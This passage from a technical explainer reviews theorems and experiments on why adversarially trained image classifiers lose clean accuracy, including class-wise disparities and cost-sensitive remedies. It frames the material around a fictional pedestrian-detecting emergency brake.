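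To use an overlap argument, an engineer would have to find inputs with different correct labels that lie within the budget of each other, using the threat model's distance measure, and show that they are common enough to matter. A test set can show that such pairs exist, but it can't rule them out, because a larger sample may contain closer ones. In the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, just under 3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images misled most of the human raters as well as the network, which suggests a little overlap. Researchers dispute whether the classes in real image sets come close enough to explain the measured losses in accuracy. Yang and colleagues, whose work the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites, suspect current training methods instead.

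### Too little training data

Even when an accurate and robust model exists, there may be too little training data to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that are normally distributed around centres $+\theta$ and $-\theta$ in $d$ dimensions. Each centre is at distance $\sqrt d$ from zero, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$, which may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner must estimate $\theta$ from labelled examples.

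One training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability. The example is a very noisy copy of $\theta$, but the noise mostly cancels when the model adds up its $d$ coordinates. An attacker can choose changes that prevent this cancellation. After $n$ examples, each learned weight is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which lets the attacker shift the model's score by roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The unattacked score is about $d$, so the shift is small by comparison only when $n$ is well above $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ when the noise is at its largest.

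Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough for budgets up to 1/4. They also proved that no learning algorithm can manage with many fewer. If

$$n\;\le\;c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant $c$, the expected robust error is practically 50%, which a model could match by always giving the same answer. Apart from the logarithm, an image with 100 times as many pixels would need about ten times as many examples. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem gives no actual number of images for a real data set.

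The proof of this lower limit also uses overlap between the classes, but here the overlap depends on what the learner knows. After a few examples, the learner has only a rough estimate of $\theta$. If every coordinate of that estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$, an attacker can subtract the estimate from the inputs of one class and add it to those of the other. The two classes are then indistinguishable based on the examples alone. With more examples, the coordinates of the estimate grow until they exceed $\varepsilon$. The attacker needs no access to the model, because one fixed change per class works against every algorithm that learned from the same examples.

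This conflict disappears with unlimited data, as Tsipras and colleagues note in comparing it with their own. The theorem shows that robust accuracy needs more examples, but not that a robust model makes more clean errors. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) constructs a problem in which adversarial training on a limited sample reduces clean accuracy, even though one predictor is best on both measures. Because the problem is convex, the reduction cannot be the result of training getting stuck at a poor solution. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) studies models that predict a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian. It assumes normally distributed inputs and examines how the trade-off depends on the size and quality of the training data and the size of the model.

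The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A model that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robust accuracy. A linear classifier cannot round, so it still needs far more examples. Adding a similar thresholding layer considerably reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, whose digits are almost purely black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

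An engineer who thinks a lack of data causes the conflict can test this with learning curves. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of three image sets. On the largest, with more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a robust network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. A gap that wide is a clear sign that the training set was too small for robust accuracy.

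For the brake, the relevant curve shows the difference in clean accuracy between a hardened and an ordinary detector when each is trained on a quarter, half and all of the road images. The difference may not shrink as images are added. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST when images were few, but robust models fell behind ordinary ones as the training set grew. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) starts from this finding. On CIFAR-10, however, the extra photographs used by Carmon and colleagues narrowed the difference. If the brake's curve shrinks, that would justify collecting more data, but if it stays level or grows, that would suggest fragile features or overlap.

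### The 2026 theorem on linear transformers

Kumano proved a theorem that covers both outcomes, no loss and a guaranteed loss, within one family of tasks. It concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models, simplified to use linear attention. The network uses in-context learning, which means it works out a new task from several labelled examples given alongside the input it has to classify, without any change to its parameters. Every task has two normally distributed classes centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the tasks differ only in how they rotate the data. The attacker may move the input by a total length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ but cannot change the examples.

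The theorem compares the adversarially trained network's clean error with the lowest clean error that any classifier could have on the task:

$$\text{excess clean error}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \varepsilon=0 \text{ or } r=1,\\ C>0 & \text{if } \varepsilon>0 \text{ and } r\ge 2.\end{cases}$$

To find $r$, choose axes along which the noise is independent, keep those on which the class centres differ, and count how many different noise variances they have. If all these variances are equal, $r$ is 1. The theorem also requires that:

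- every direction contains some noise, and the class centres are distinct;
- the attack is too short to cancel the difference between the classes, so $\varepsilon\sqrt d<\lVert\mu\rVert$;
- the network has at least $r$ layers;
- the training loss is smooth, convex and decreasing, like the usual logistic loss;
- training finds the true minimum, with infinitely many tasks and infinitely many examples per task.

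The loss comes from how the classifier weights its features. If $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its variance, the most accurate classifier gives the feature the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, so low-variance features count for more. The most robust classifier uses $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$, where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's budget. When all variances are equal, adding $\tau$ shrinks every weight by the same factor and no prediction changes, so ordinary training already gives the most robust classifier possible. When the variances differ, $\tau$ reduces the weight of low-variance features most.

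Suppose a classifier uses two features, a noisy one with mean 2 and variance 1 and a quiet one with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, since each mean is two standard deviations from zero. The most accurate classifier gives the quiet feature ten times the weight of the noisy one and reaches 99.8% clean accuracy, but an attack of length 1 reduces its accuracy to almost zero. The classifier that best resists this attack gives the quiet feature only a fifth of the noisy one's weight, and has 97.9% clean and 84.6% robust accuracy. It loses clean accuracy for much the same reason as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues: the quiet feature is informative but easy to push across zero.

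This loss remains even with unlimited data. Kumano also found that robustness requires more examples, as Schmidt and colleagues had. Under further assumptions, one example per task is enough to come close to the best clean error, but coming equally close to the best robust error takes a number proportional to $\sqrt d$.

Variances in real data are hardly ever exactly equal, so an engineer could establish $r\ge 2$ almost automatically and would learn little from it. The constant $C$ matters more, and it can be negligible when the variances are similar or the attack is weak. To estimate it, the engineer needs the means and variances of the features, and evidence that the classes are roughly normal and that future tasks share the same means and variances apart from a rotation. Kumano names the assumptions of normality and shared structure as the main restrictions. The proofs are also very new.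 Kumano discloses that generative AI tools supplied critical parts of them, and reports having checked every proof independently.

Kumano's experiments on photographs used six-layer transformers with ordinary attention, which the theorem does not cover. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy only from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the variation between training runs.

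## When can one model be both accurate and robust?

If inputs from different classes lie more than twice the perturbation budget apart, a classifier exists that labels every input correctly, even under every allowed attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found gaps of that size in four standard image datasets and concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. Yet robust models lose clean accuracy on some of these datasets. Researchers have suggested that the models are too simple, that there is too little training data, or that the usual definition of robustness is flawed.

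### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For every training and test image, they searched for the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance they found in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes.

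| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual ε | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The distance has to exceed 2ε to rule out overlap. It does in all four datasets, though only by a factor of 1.5 in SVHN. Yang and colleagues first removed a few faulty images. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, once labelled as a 1 and once as a 5, so no classifier can match both labels.

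Their theorem covers any data in which different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, the classifier computes a score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}\big(x,\ \text{class } i\big),$$

where the distance runs to the nearest possible member of the class, and then picks the class with the lowest score. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and, going by the table, at least 0.212 from everything else. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most 0.1, the photograph is at most 0.1 from the cats and still at least 0.112 from every other class, so the answer remains "cat". UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, the research group's plain-language account, puts the limit for CIFAR-10 at 0.105, more than three times the usual budget.

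The scores are locally Lipschitz, meaning that within distance $r$ of a real input, moving the input by $t$ changes each score by at most $t/r$. Trained networks are often far steeper. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured an average steepness of 426 for an ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES training with $\beta=6$. The proof also requires the correct class to lead by a sufficient margin, so low steepness alone is not enough. A network trained with a penalty on steep gradients had a steepness of 29, close to that of the adversarially trained one, but only 81% clean and 21% robust accuracy.

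The theorem does not contradict the impossibility proof of Tsipras and colleagues. The weak features in that proof follow normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so the two classes overlap.

### From a dataset to the road

The theorem requires a gap between all possible inputs of different classes, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only the images in a dataset. None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lay closer than 0.22 to a training image of another class. If the test images are a random sample, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of new images from the same source lie closer than that. But this bound covers only distances to the 50,000 training images, so two new images of different classes could still be closer to each other.

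An image can also be far from the wrong classes without being close to the right one. A new photograph of a cat may be 0.22 from the nearest training image of a dog and 0.4 from the nearest training image of a cat. A program that labels it by the nearest training image would call it a dog, even without an attack. The classifier in the proof avoids this mistake because it measures the distance to every possible image of a cat, which nobody can do in practice.

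NeurIPS reviewers of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) raised similar objections in their published reviews. One doubted that real-world classes are well separated at all, since lighting and lenses vary and objects hide one another. This doubt is justified for the emergency brake. On a dark road, every pixel of a pedestrian may differ from the background by no more than 16/255. The image is then within 16/255 of an image of the same road without the pedestrian, and an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can make the two images identical. To claim separation for the brake, an engineer would need to exclude such scenes from the operating domain or show that they are rare enough to fit within the permitted miss rate.

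Even when the classes are separated, training still has to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues showed that standard network architectures can at least represent one for a fixed set of images. When they included the test images in the training data, they obtained 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but these figures measure only how well a network can fit images it has already seen. Adversarial training of the same architecture without the test images gave 83.5% clean and 43.5% robust accuracy. Like the network of Schmidt and colleagues, this one did far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images.

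Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On SVHN it raised a TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 dropout raised clean accuracy by at most 2 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and robust accuracy was measured with a 10-step attack, though a stronger attack led to similar conclusions. Another reviewer complained that the paper offered no method for achieving both kinds of accuracy and that dropout was not a solution. The CIFAR-10 results support the complaint about dropout.

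### Models that are too simple

A robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks in which simple models must trade accuracy against robustness but more complex models need not. In one task, each feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%. With 40,000 features, their sum is on average 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 200, so a model that adds them up is right more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 1/2 can shift the sum by 20,000 and make the model wrong practically every time. Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack, as in the similar task by Schmidt and colleagues.

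For models that add up some of the features without rounding, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ \ge\ 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant that depends on the attacker's budget. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%. The task itself permits a nearly perfect model, so the conflict comes entirely from the restriction to simple ones.

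The remedy in that task takes little computation, but in Nakkiran's other construction it takes an infeasible amount. Each input consists of a string of $n$ bits and one extra number, which is 0 or ε depending on the label. The label can also be computed from the bits, but only in time that grows exponentially with $n$. An ordinary model can use the extra number to classify every input correctly. Once an attacker has erased that number, any model that runs in a feasible time can do little better than guess.

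The classes in this task are well separated, because two inputs with different labels differ in at least one bit and are therefore at least 1 apart. For any budget below 1/2, the theorem of Yang and colleagues guarantees that a perfect classifier exists, but no computer could run one for large $n$. Nakkiran considers such an extreme task unlikely in nature, but suggests a milder version that is hard only for networks up to a certain size.

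Ordinary training may also favour decision boundaries that are too simple to be robust. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports an experiment in which three small networks of different widths and depths all learned such boundaries on a two-class problem. A nearest-neighbour classifier was much more robust.

### How large a robust model must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a minimum size for a model that fits its training data smoothly. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, and the labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If a model with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2-\kappa$, it has fitted part of the noise. Its Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output can change, is then at least of the order of

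$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With about as many parameters as examples, the steepness is at least of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping it constant as the data grow takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, which means that when the input dimension $d$ is large, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. A single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore has only about an $e^{-nd/L^2}$ chance of matching $n$ noisy labels. A family of models with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

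Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Assuming the digits really vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, the law gives a minimum of 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they estimated a minimum of at least 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative, and a maker should not use them to choose the size of a pedestrian detector. The law applies to limits on total pixel change rather than on the change to each pixel, and it assumes noisy labels. It also gives only a minimum size, so a larger model may still fail.

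Other assumptions about the data give different answers. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough when isoperimetry does not hold. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) links the law to robust error on new data, a connection that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. A model that fits noisy training data too closely, and is smooth relative to the attack, must have a higher robust error on new data than on the training data. For arbitrary data, the paper's lower bound on steepness grows only as $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that factor is about 1.004, so the bound is very weak.

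### Too little data, and a remedy

Adversarial training can raise clean error even when a perfect robust solution exists and the model is flexible enough to represent it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 2, and the only training example reveals the third weight. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit this example, which are 0, 0 and 2.

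Suppose the training data also includes a second, correctly labelled example in which the first two features are 1 and the third is 0. The first two weights must then add up to 1, and the smallest weights that fit both examples are 1/2, 1/2 and 2. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the features vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the mean squared error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 to 2.75. Adversarial training can have the same effect because it adds altered copies of the training examples. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the extra examples do not increase this error if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the examples together determine every weight.

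Their remedy is robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues used with unlabelled photographs. The robust model must fit the training examples and their altered copies while staying as close as possible to an ordinary model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs. In the example, those inputs show that the second feature varies much more than the first, so errors in its weight matter more. The resulting weights are 10/11, 1/11 and 2, and the error falls to 0.09. For linear regression without label noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and that its robust error is as low as its clean error.

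No such proof exists for deep networks, but the experiments are encouraging. On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy shrank as labelled data increased, and robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size. When trained against small rotations and shifts, it reached 95.8% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training without the extra images. Training against pixel changes still reduced clean accuracy in the like-for-like comparison by Carmon and colleagues.

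Raghunathan and colleagues also argue that a lack of data explains the trade-off better than an inherent conflict does. They reason that people can classify imperceptibly altered images, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. This is persuasive for most images, but less so for the few attacked images that misled most of the human raters in Bartoldson and colleagues' study.

### A definition that requires constancy

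The standard definition of robust error requires a model to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of an input. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that this is a poor goal on its own, because a classifier that always names the same class would meet it. The standard definition therefore also requires the answer to be correct, but it uses the original input's correct answer for the whole neighbourhood. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* identifies this as a source of the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

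Suppose that 90% of people would see a pedestrian in the original image but only 60% in a slightly altered one. A model that reports these probabilities exactly has no error on either image. Under the training objective of Mądry and colleagues, though, its 60% counts as an error, because the objective compares it with the original 90%. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the label probabilities can thus fail to minimise the robust error. The proposed replacement, SCORE, compares the model with the true probabilities at the altered image:

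$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} D\big(p(y\mid x'),\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big).$$

Here $p$ gives the true label probabilities, $p_\theta$ gives the model's, and $D$ is a distance between them. A model whose probabilities match the true ones now has zero error, so the definition no longer forces accuracy and robustness to conflict.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so SCORE can't be computed directly. It differs from the usual robust error, measured with the same distance, by at most a constant $C$. This constant is the largest change in the true probabilities within an input's neighbourhood, averaged over all inputs. Developers can therefore train a model to reduce the usual error instead, up to a point. In an artificial task with $C\approx0.12$, SCORE fell until the usual error reached about 0.12, then rose as further training lowered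 the usual error and made the model smoother than the true probabilities. For real images, $C$ is also unknown, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training.

If each image has one certain label that all its altered versions share, $C$ is zero and the redefinition changes nothing. The wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between real photographs do not settle whether this condition holds, because an altered photograph can look like another class while still being far from any real photograph of that class.

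SCORE would be too lenient as a security requirement for the brake, because "no pedestrian" would be an acceptable answer once an attack has made the pedestrian unrecognisable. It may still be useful as a training objective.

### How far the robust boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on how far robustness can shift the decision boundary. They consider two classes and a classifier whose boundary can take any shape. The Bayes boundary is the one with the lowest possible clean error, and the robust boundary has the lowest robust error for budget $\varepsilon$. Within any bounded part of the input space,

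$$\text{distance between the boundaries}\ \le\ \begin{cases}C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

Reducing the budget to a quarter therefore halves the first limit and quarters the second. An earlier limit by Morris and Murray was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, so the same reduction would shrink it by less than 0.1% for a CIFAR-10 image.

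The theorem assumes that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other farther from the Bayes boundary, and that inputs can occur everywhere, including on the boundary. It therefore covers overlapping classes, which the theorem of Yang and colleagues excludes. Near the Bayes boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, so choosing the wrong side reduces accuracy only slightly. In a bounded region, the added clean error is at most proportional to the square of the distance between the boundaries, so it is of order $\varepsilon$ with corners and $\varepsilon^2$ without them. This is consistent with Kumano's theorem, in which the loss is positive for a fixed budget but can be negligible when the attack is weak.

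The result provides no number for a given detector and a budget of 8/255, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution of inputs and typically grow with the dimension. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension, reaching something like $10^{20}$ with only ten features and $\varepsilon=0.1$. ChatGPT supplied the first proof of one lemma for this version, which the three mathematicians rewrote and take responsibility for.

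### Using the theorems in an assurance case

Model B misses 3% of pedestrians in ordinary use, above the 2% limit, and its maker might argue that security makes the excess unavoidable. An assurance case for the fictional brake can use an existence theorem to challenge that argument. If measurements on road images show well-separated classes, the argument is weak, and the maker has reason to try more data, a larger model or robust self-training. But the theorem doesn't establish what data, computing power or training method would be needed to find a better detector, so the maker cannot use it to claim that one is achievable in practice.

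An impossibility theorem can support the opposite decision. If an engineer shows that the theorem's assumptions hold for the brake's images and attacks, the engineer may state in the case that no detector using this camera can meet both limits. The maker would then have to add another sensor, restrict where the brake operates or revise a requirement.

Neither kind of theorem is evidence that Model B, or any other trained detector, meets its requirements. The 3% and 40% miss rates come from tests of Model B, and the case has to justify them by the quality of the test images and the strength of the attacks.

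## Which classes lose accuracy, and which hazards follow?

Adversarial training adds far more clean errors in some classes than in others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without it. After ordinary training, each class had a clean error of about 7%, give or take 5 points. After adversarial training, the average was 15.5%, but the network misclassified 32.8% of cats and only 6.1% of cars. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so class imbalance can't explain the difference.

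The full results by class put the error for cats slightly higher, at 34.8%. These are seven of the ten classes:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary model | Clean error, robust model | Robust error, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
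| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary model's robust error was 100% in every class. Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least protection. Their clean error rose by 23.5 points, while their robust error fell by only 17.3. For cars, clean error rose by 4.3 points and robust error fell by 65.7.

The classes differ much less in relative terms, with clean error roughly tripling for cats and slightly more than tripling for cars. Hazards depend on how many mistakes a model makes, so the increase in percentage points matters more for a safety claim. But the ratios suggest an easy early check, because the robust version of a model will probably make the most mistakes in the classes where the ordinary version is already weak. The same pattern appeared with a larger network and on the SVHN house numbers, where clean error rose from 6.1% to 19.8% for the digit 8 but only from 2.7%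 to 6.2% for the digit 1.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary models also have weak classes, on six datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Different architectures tended to have the same weak classes, and changing the training settings made little difference, so the cause probably lies in the images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where they also tested robust models, adversarial training widened the gaps between classes. They warn that a model with good average robustness is dangerous if people are its weak class, because an attacker can choose to target that class.

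More recent models have the same weak classes. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, rated 22 robust models class by class without running any attacks. For each image, they subtracted the model's highest probability for a wrong class from its probability for the correct one, and converted the difference into a length that any successful attack must exceed. Misclassified images scored 0. Cats had the lowest average score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. The scores measure robustness rather than clean error, and they rely on generated images that resemble real ones.

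Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally. This holds for the gap between the best and worst class, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 on CIFAR-10, but their other measures suggest the opposite. The model with the highest average score also had the highest worst-class score and the lowest inequality relative to its average. Choosing a less robust model would therefore not have protected the cat class better.

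### Why hard classes lose more

Benz and colleagues suggest that a class is hard when another class looks similar. When models misclassify a cat, they usually label it a dog, and they mistake dogs for cats at a similar rate. CIFAR-100 sorts its hundred classes into 20 groups, and most errors are between classes in the same group. For example, models often confuse the five classes of people with one another, but hardly ever with reptiles.

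Adversarial training makes this worse because it treats the classes as if they were closer together. Xu and colleagues proved this for two equally common, normally distributed classes, one more widely scattered than the other. An attacker can push every input towards the other class by ε, so the most robust linear classifier is the one that would be most accurate if both class centres were ε closer to the middle. Moving the centres inward shifts the best decision boundary towards the more scattered class.

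For example, suppose an easy class is centred at −2 with standard deviation 1, and a hard class at +2 with standard deviation 2. The most accurate boundary is at −0.34, with a clean error of 4.8% for the easy class and 12.1% for the hard one. If an attacker can move inputs by 1, the most robust boundary is at +0.24. The easy class's clean error falls to 1.3%, while the hard class's rises to 18.9%. The average rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%, which hides the larger changes in each class.

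In real image datasets, clean error usually rises in every class. Xu and colleagues reproduce this by adding weak features that an attacker can reverse, like those in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Clean error then rises in both classes, but more in the hard class.

### Why rare classes lose more

A class can also lose accuracy because it is rare. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) analysed two classes with the same spread, one more common than the other. In their example, the rare class has a mean of 1 on each of four strong features and 0.5 on each of 48 weak features. The common class has means of −1 and −0.5 on the same features and is about 7.4 times as frequent. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift each one by 0.75.

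The most accurate classifier has a clean error below 0.1% on both classes. The most robust classifier also has an error below 0.1% on the common class, but it misclassifies half of the clean inputs in the rare class. Its overall clean accuracy is still 94%, because rare inputs make up only 12% of the total.

The robust classifier ignores the 48 weak features and adds up the four strong ones. Half their sum is on average +2 for the rare class and −2 for the common one, with a standard deviation of 1. An attack can move these averages to +0.5 and −0.5. The evidence is then so weak that guessing the common class is usually right, and the best threshold for answering "rare" rises to +2. Clean inputs give much stronger evidence, but the classifier still uses the +2 threshold, so it labels half of the rare inputs as common.

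If both classes were equally common, the threshold would be 0 and each would have a clean error of 2.3%. A developer can get that classifier by giving the two classes equal weight in training. Robust error would then fall from 93% to 31% for the rare class, but rise from under 1% to 31% for the common class. For the brake, the rare class might be wheelchair users or children at night, and the extra errors in the common class might be false alarms.

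The theorem does not cover all kinds of data. Hu and colleagues show that robustness can narrow the gap when extreme values are much more frequent than in a normal distribution. In their experiments on MNIST, the gap grew with the imbalance. On two CIFAR-10 classes, it almost disappeared when one class was five or ten times as common as the other, because even the ordinary model misclassified nearly every image in the rare class. A small gap between ordinary and robust training therefore does not prove that a rare class is safe.

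### Remedies and their average cost

Developers can train for more equal errors. Xu and colleagues start with a finished robust model and measure each class's clean error and boundary error on 300 held-out images. If a class exceeds the average by more than a set limit, such as 5 points, they increase its weight in the training loss and continue training. Their second method gives weak classes a larger perturbation budget during training, up to 16/255, so that the model keeps its decision boundary farther from them. With the 5-point limit, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

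| Training | Clean error, average | Clean error, worst class | Robust error, average | Robust error, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| Larger weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Larger budgets | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Larger weights lowered average clean accuracy by half a point and cut the worst class's clean error by 11 points, which is a very good trade if that class matters. Combining both methods suits a security claim better because it gives the lowest worst-class robust error. On SVHN, the combination even lowered average clean error from 9.4% to 7.7%. Some of these gains may come from the additional training rather than the methods themselves.

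Benz and colleagues used a simpler rule, but it reduced average accuracy more. After each pass through the training data, they raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the weights of the others by the same amount. In a robust CIFAR-10 model, this moved the worst class from about 30 points below the average to about 10. Average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%, and robust accuracy from 48.8% to 40.2%.

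They also tried favouring a single class, as a developer might do for pedestrians. In an ordinary model, they multiplied the weight of cats by up to 100:

| Weight of cats | Accuracy on cats | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 92.9% |
| 20 | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 50 | 93.1% | 80.2% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 60.9% |

At a weight of 100, accuracy on the other nine classes averages only 57%, presumably because the model labels many of their images as cats. A pedestrian detector trained this way would miss few people but might cause a vehicle to brake for shadows and signposts.

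Other methods adjust the attack or the training goal. Shah and colleagues list several, including one by Wei and colleagues (2023) that adapts the strength of the training attacks to each class, much like the larger budgets above. Li and Liu (2023) train directly for the robustness of the worst class. On the training data, this can't produce a better average than training for the average itself, and it usually lowers the average somewhat. Jin and colleagues (2025) add a penalty based on which classes the model confuses under attack. All these methods require retraining, while the scores of Shah and colleagues can also reveal weak classes in a finished model.

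### Protecting only the dangerous confusions

Equal accuracy in every class is often more than a safety claim needs. Cost-sensitive robustness protects only against confusions that cause harm. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, list the harm in a cost matrix $C$, where $C_{jk}$ is the cost if an attacker makes the model mistake class $j$ for class $k$. A harmless confusion has cost 0. For an image $x$ of class $j$, training adds the penalty

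$$\alpha\,\log\Big(1+\sum_{k}C_{jk}\,e^{-J_k(x)}\Big)$$

to the ordinary loss. $J_k(x)$ is a guaranteed minimum for how far the score of the correct class stays ahead of the score of class $k$ under any allowed change. If that lead is large, the penalty is close to zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between robustness and clean accuracy.

They compared this with a model trained to resist all confusions equally. Robust error here is the share of relevant images for which the method can't prove that the listed confusions are impossible:

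| Dataset, ε | Confusions protected | Robust error, equal protection | Robust error, cost-sensitive | Clean error, equal protection | Clean error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4 as 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | odd digits as any other digit | 14.5% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | frog as bird | 19.9% | 1.2% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | truck as any other class | 35.6% | 15.4% | 31.8% | 31.6% |
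| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | vehicles as animals | 12.1% | 8.0% | 31.8% | 27.6% |

The gains are generally largest when the list of dangerous confusions is short. Clean error also fell in all five cases, but the comparison model was robust too, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy is lost relative to an ordinary model. A clean error above 25% on CIFAR-10 is far too high for practical use, and Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their method works only for small networks and simple attacks.

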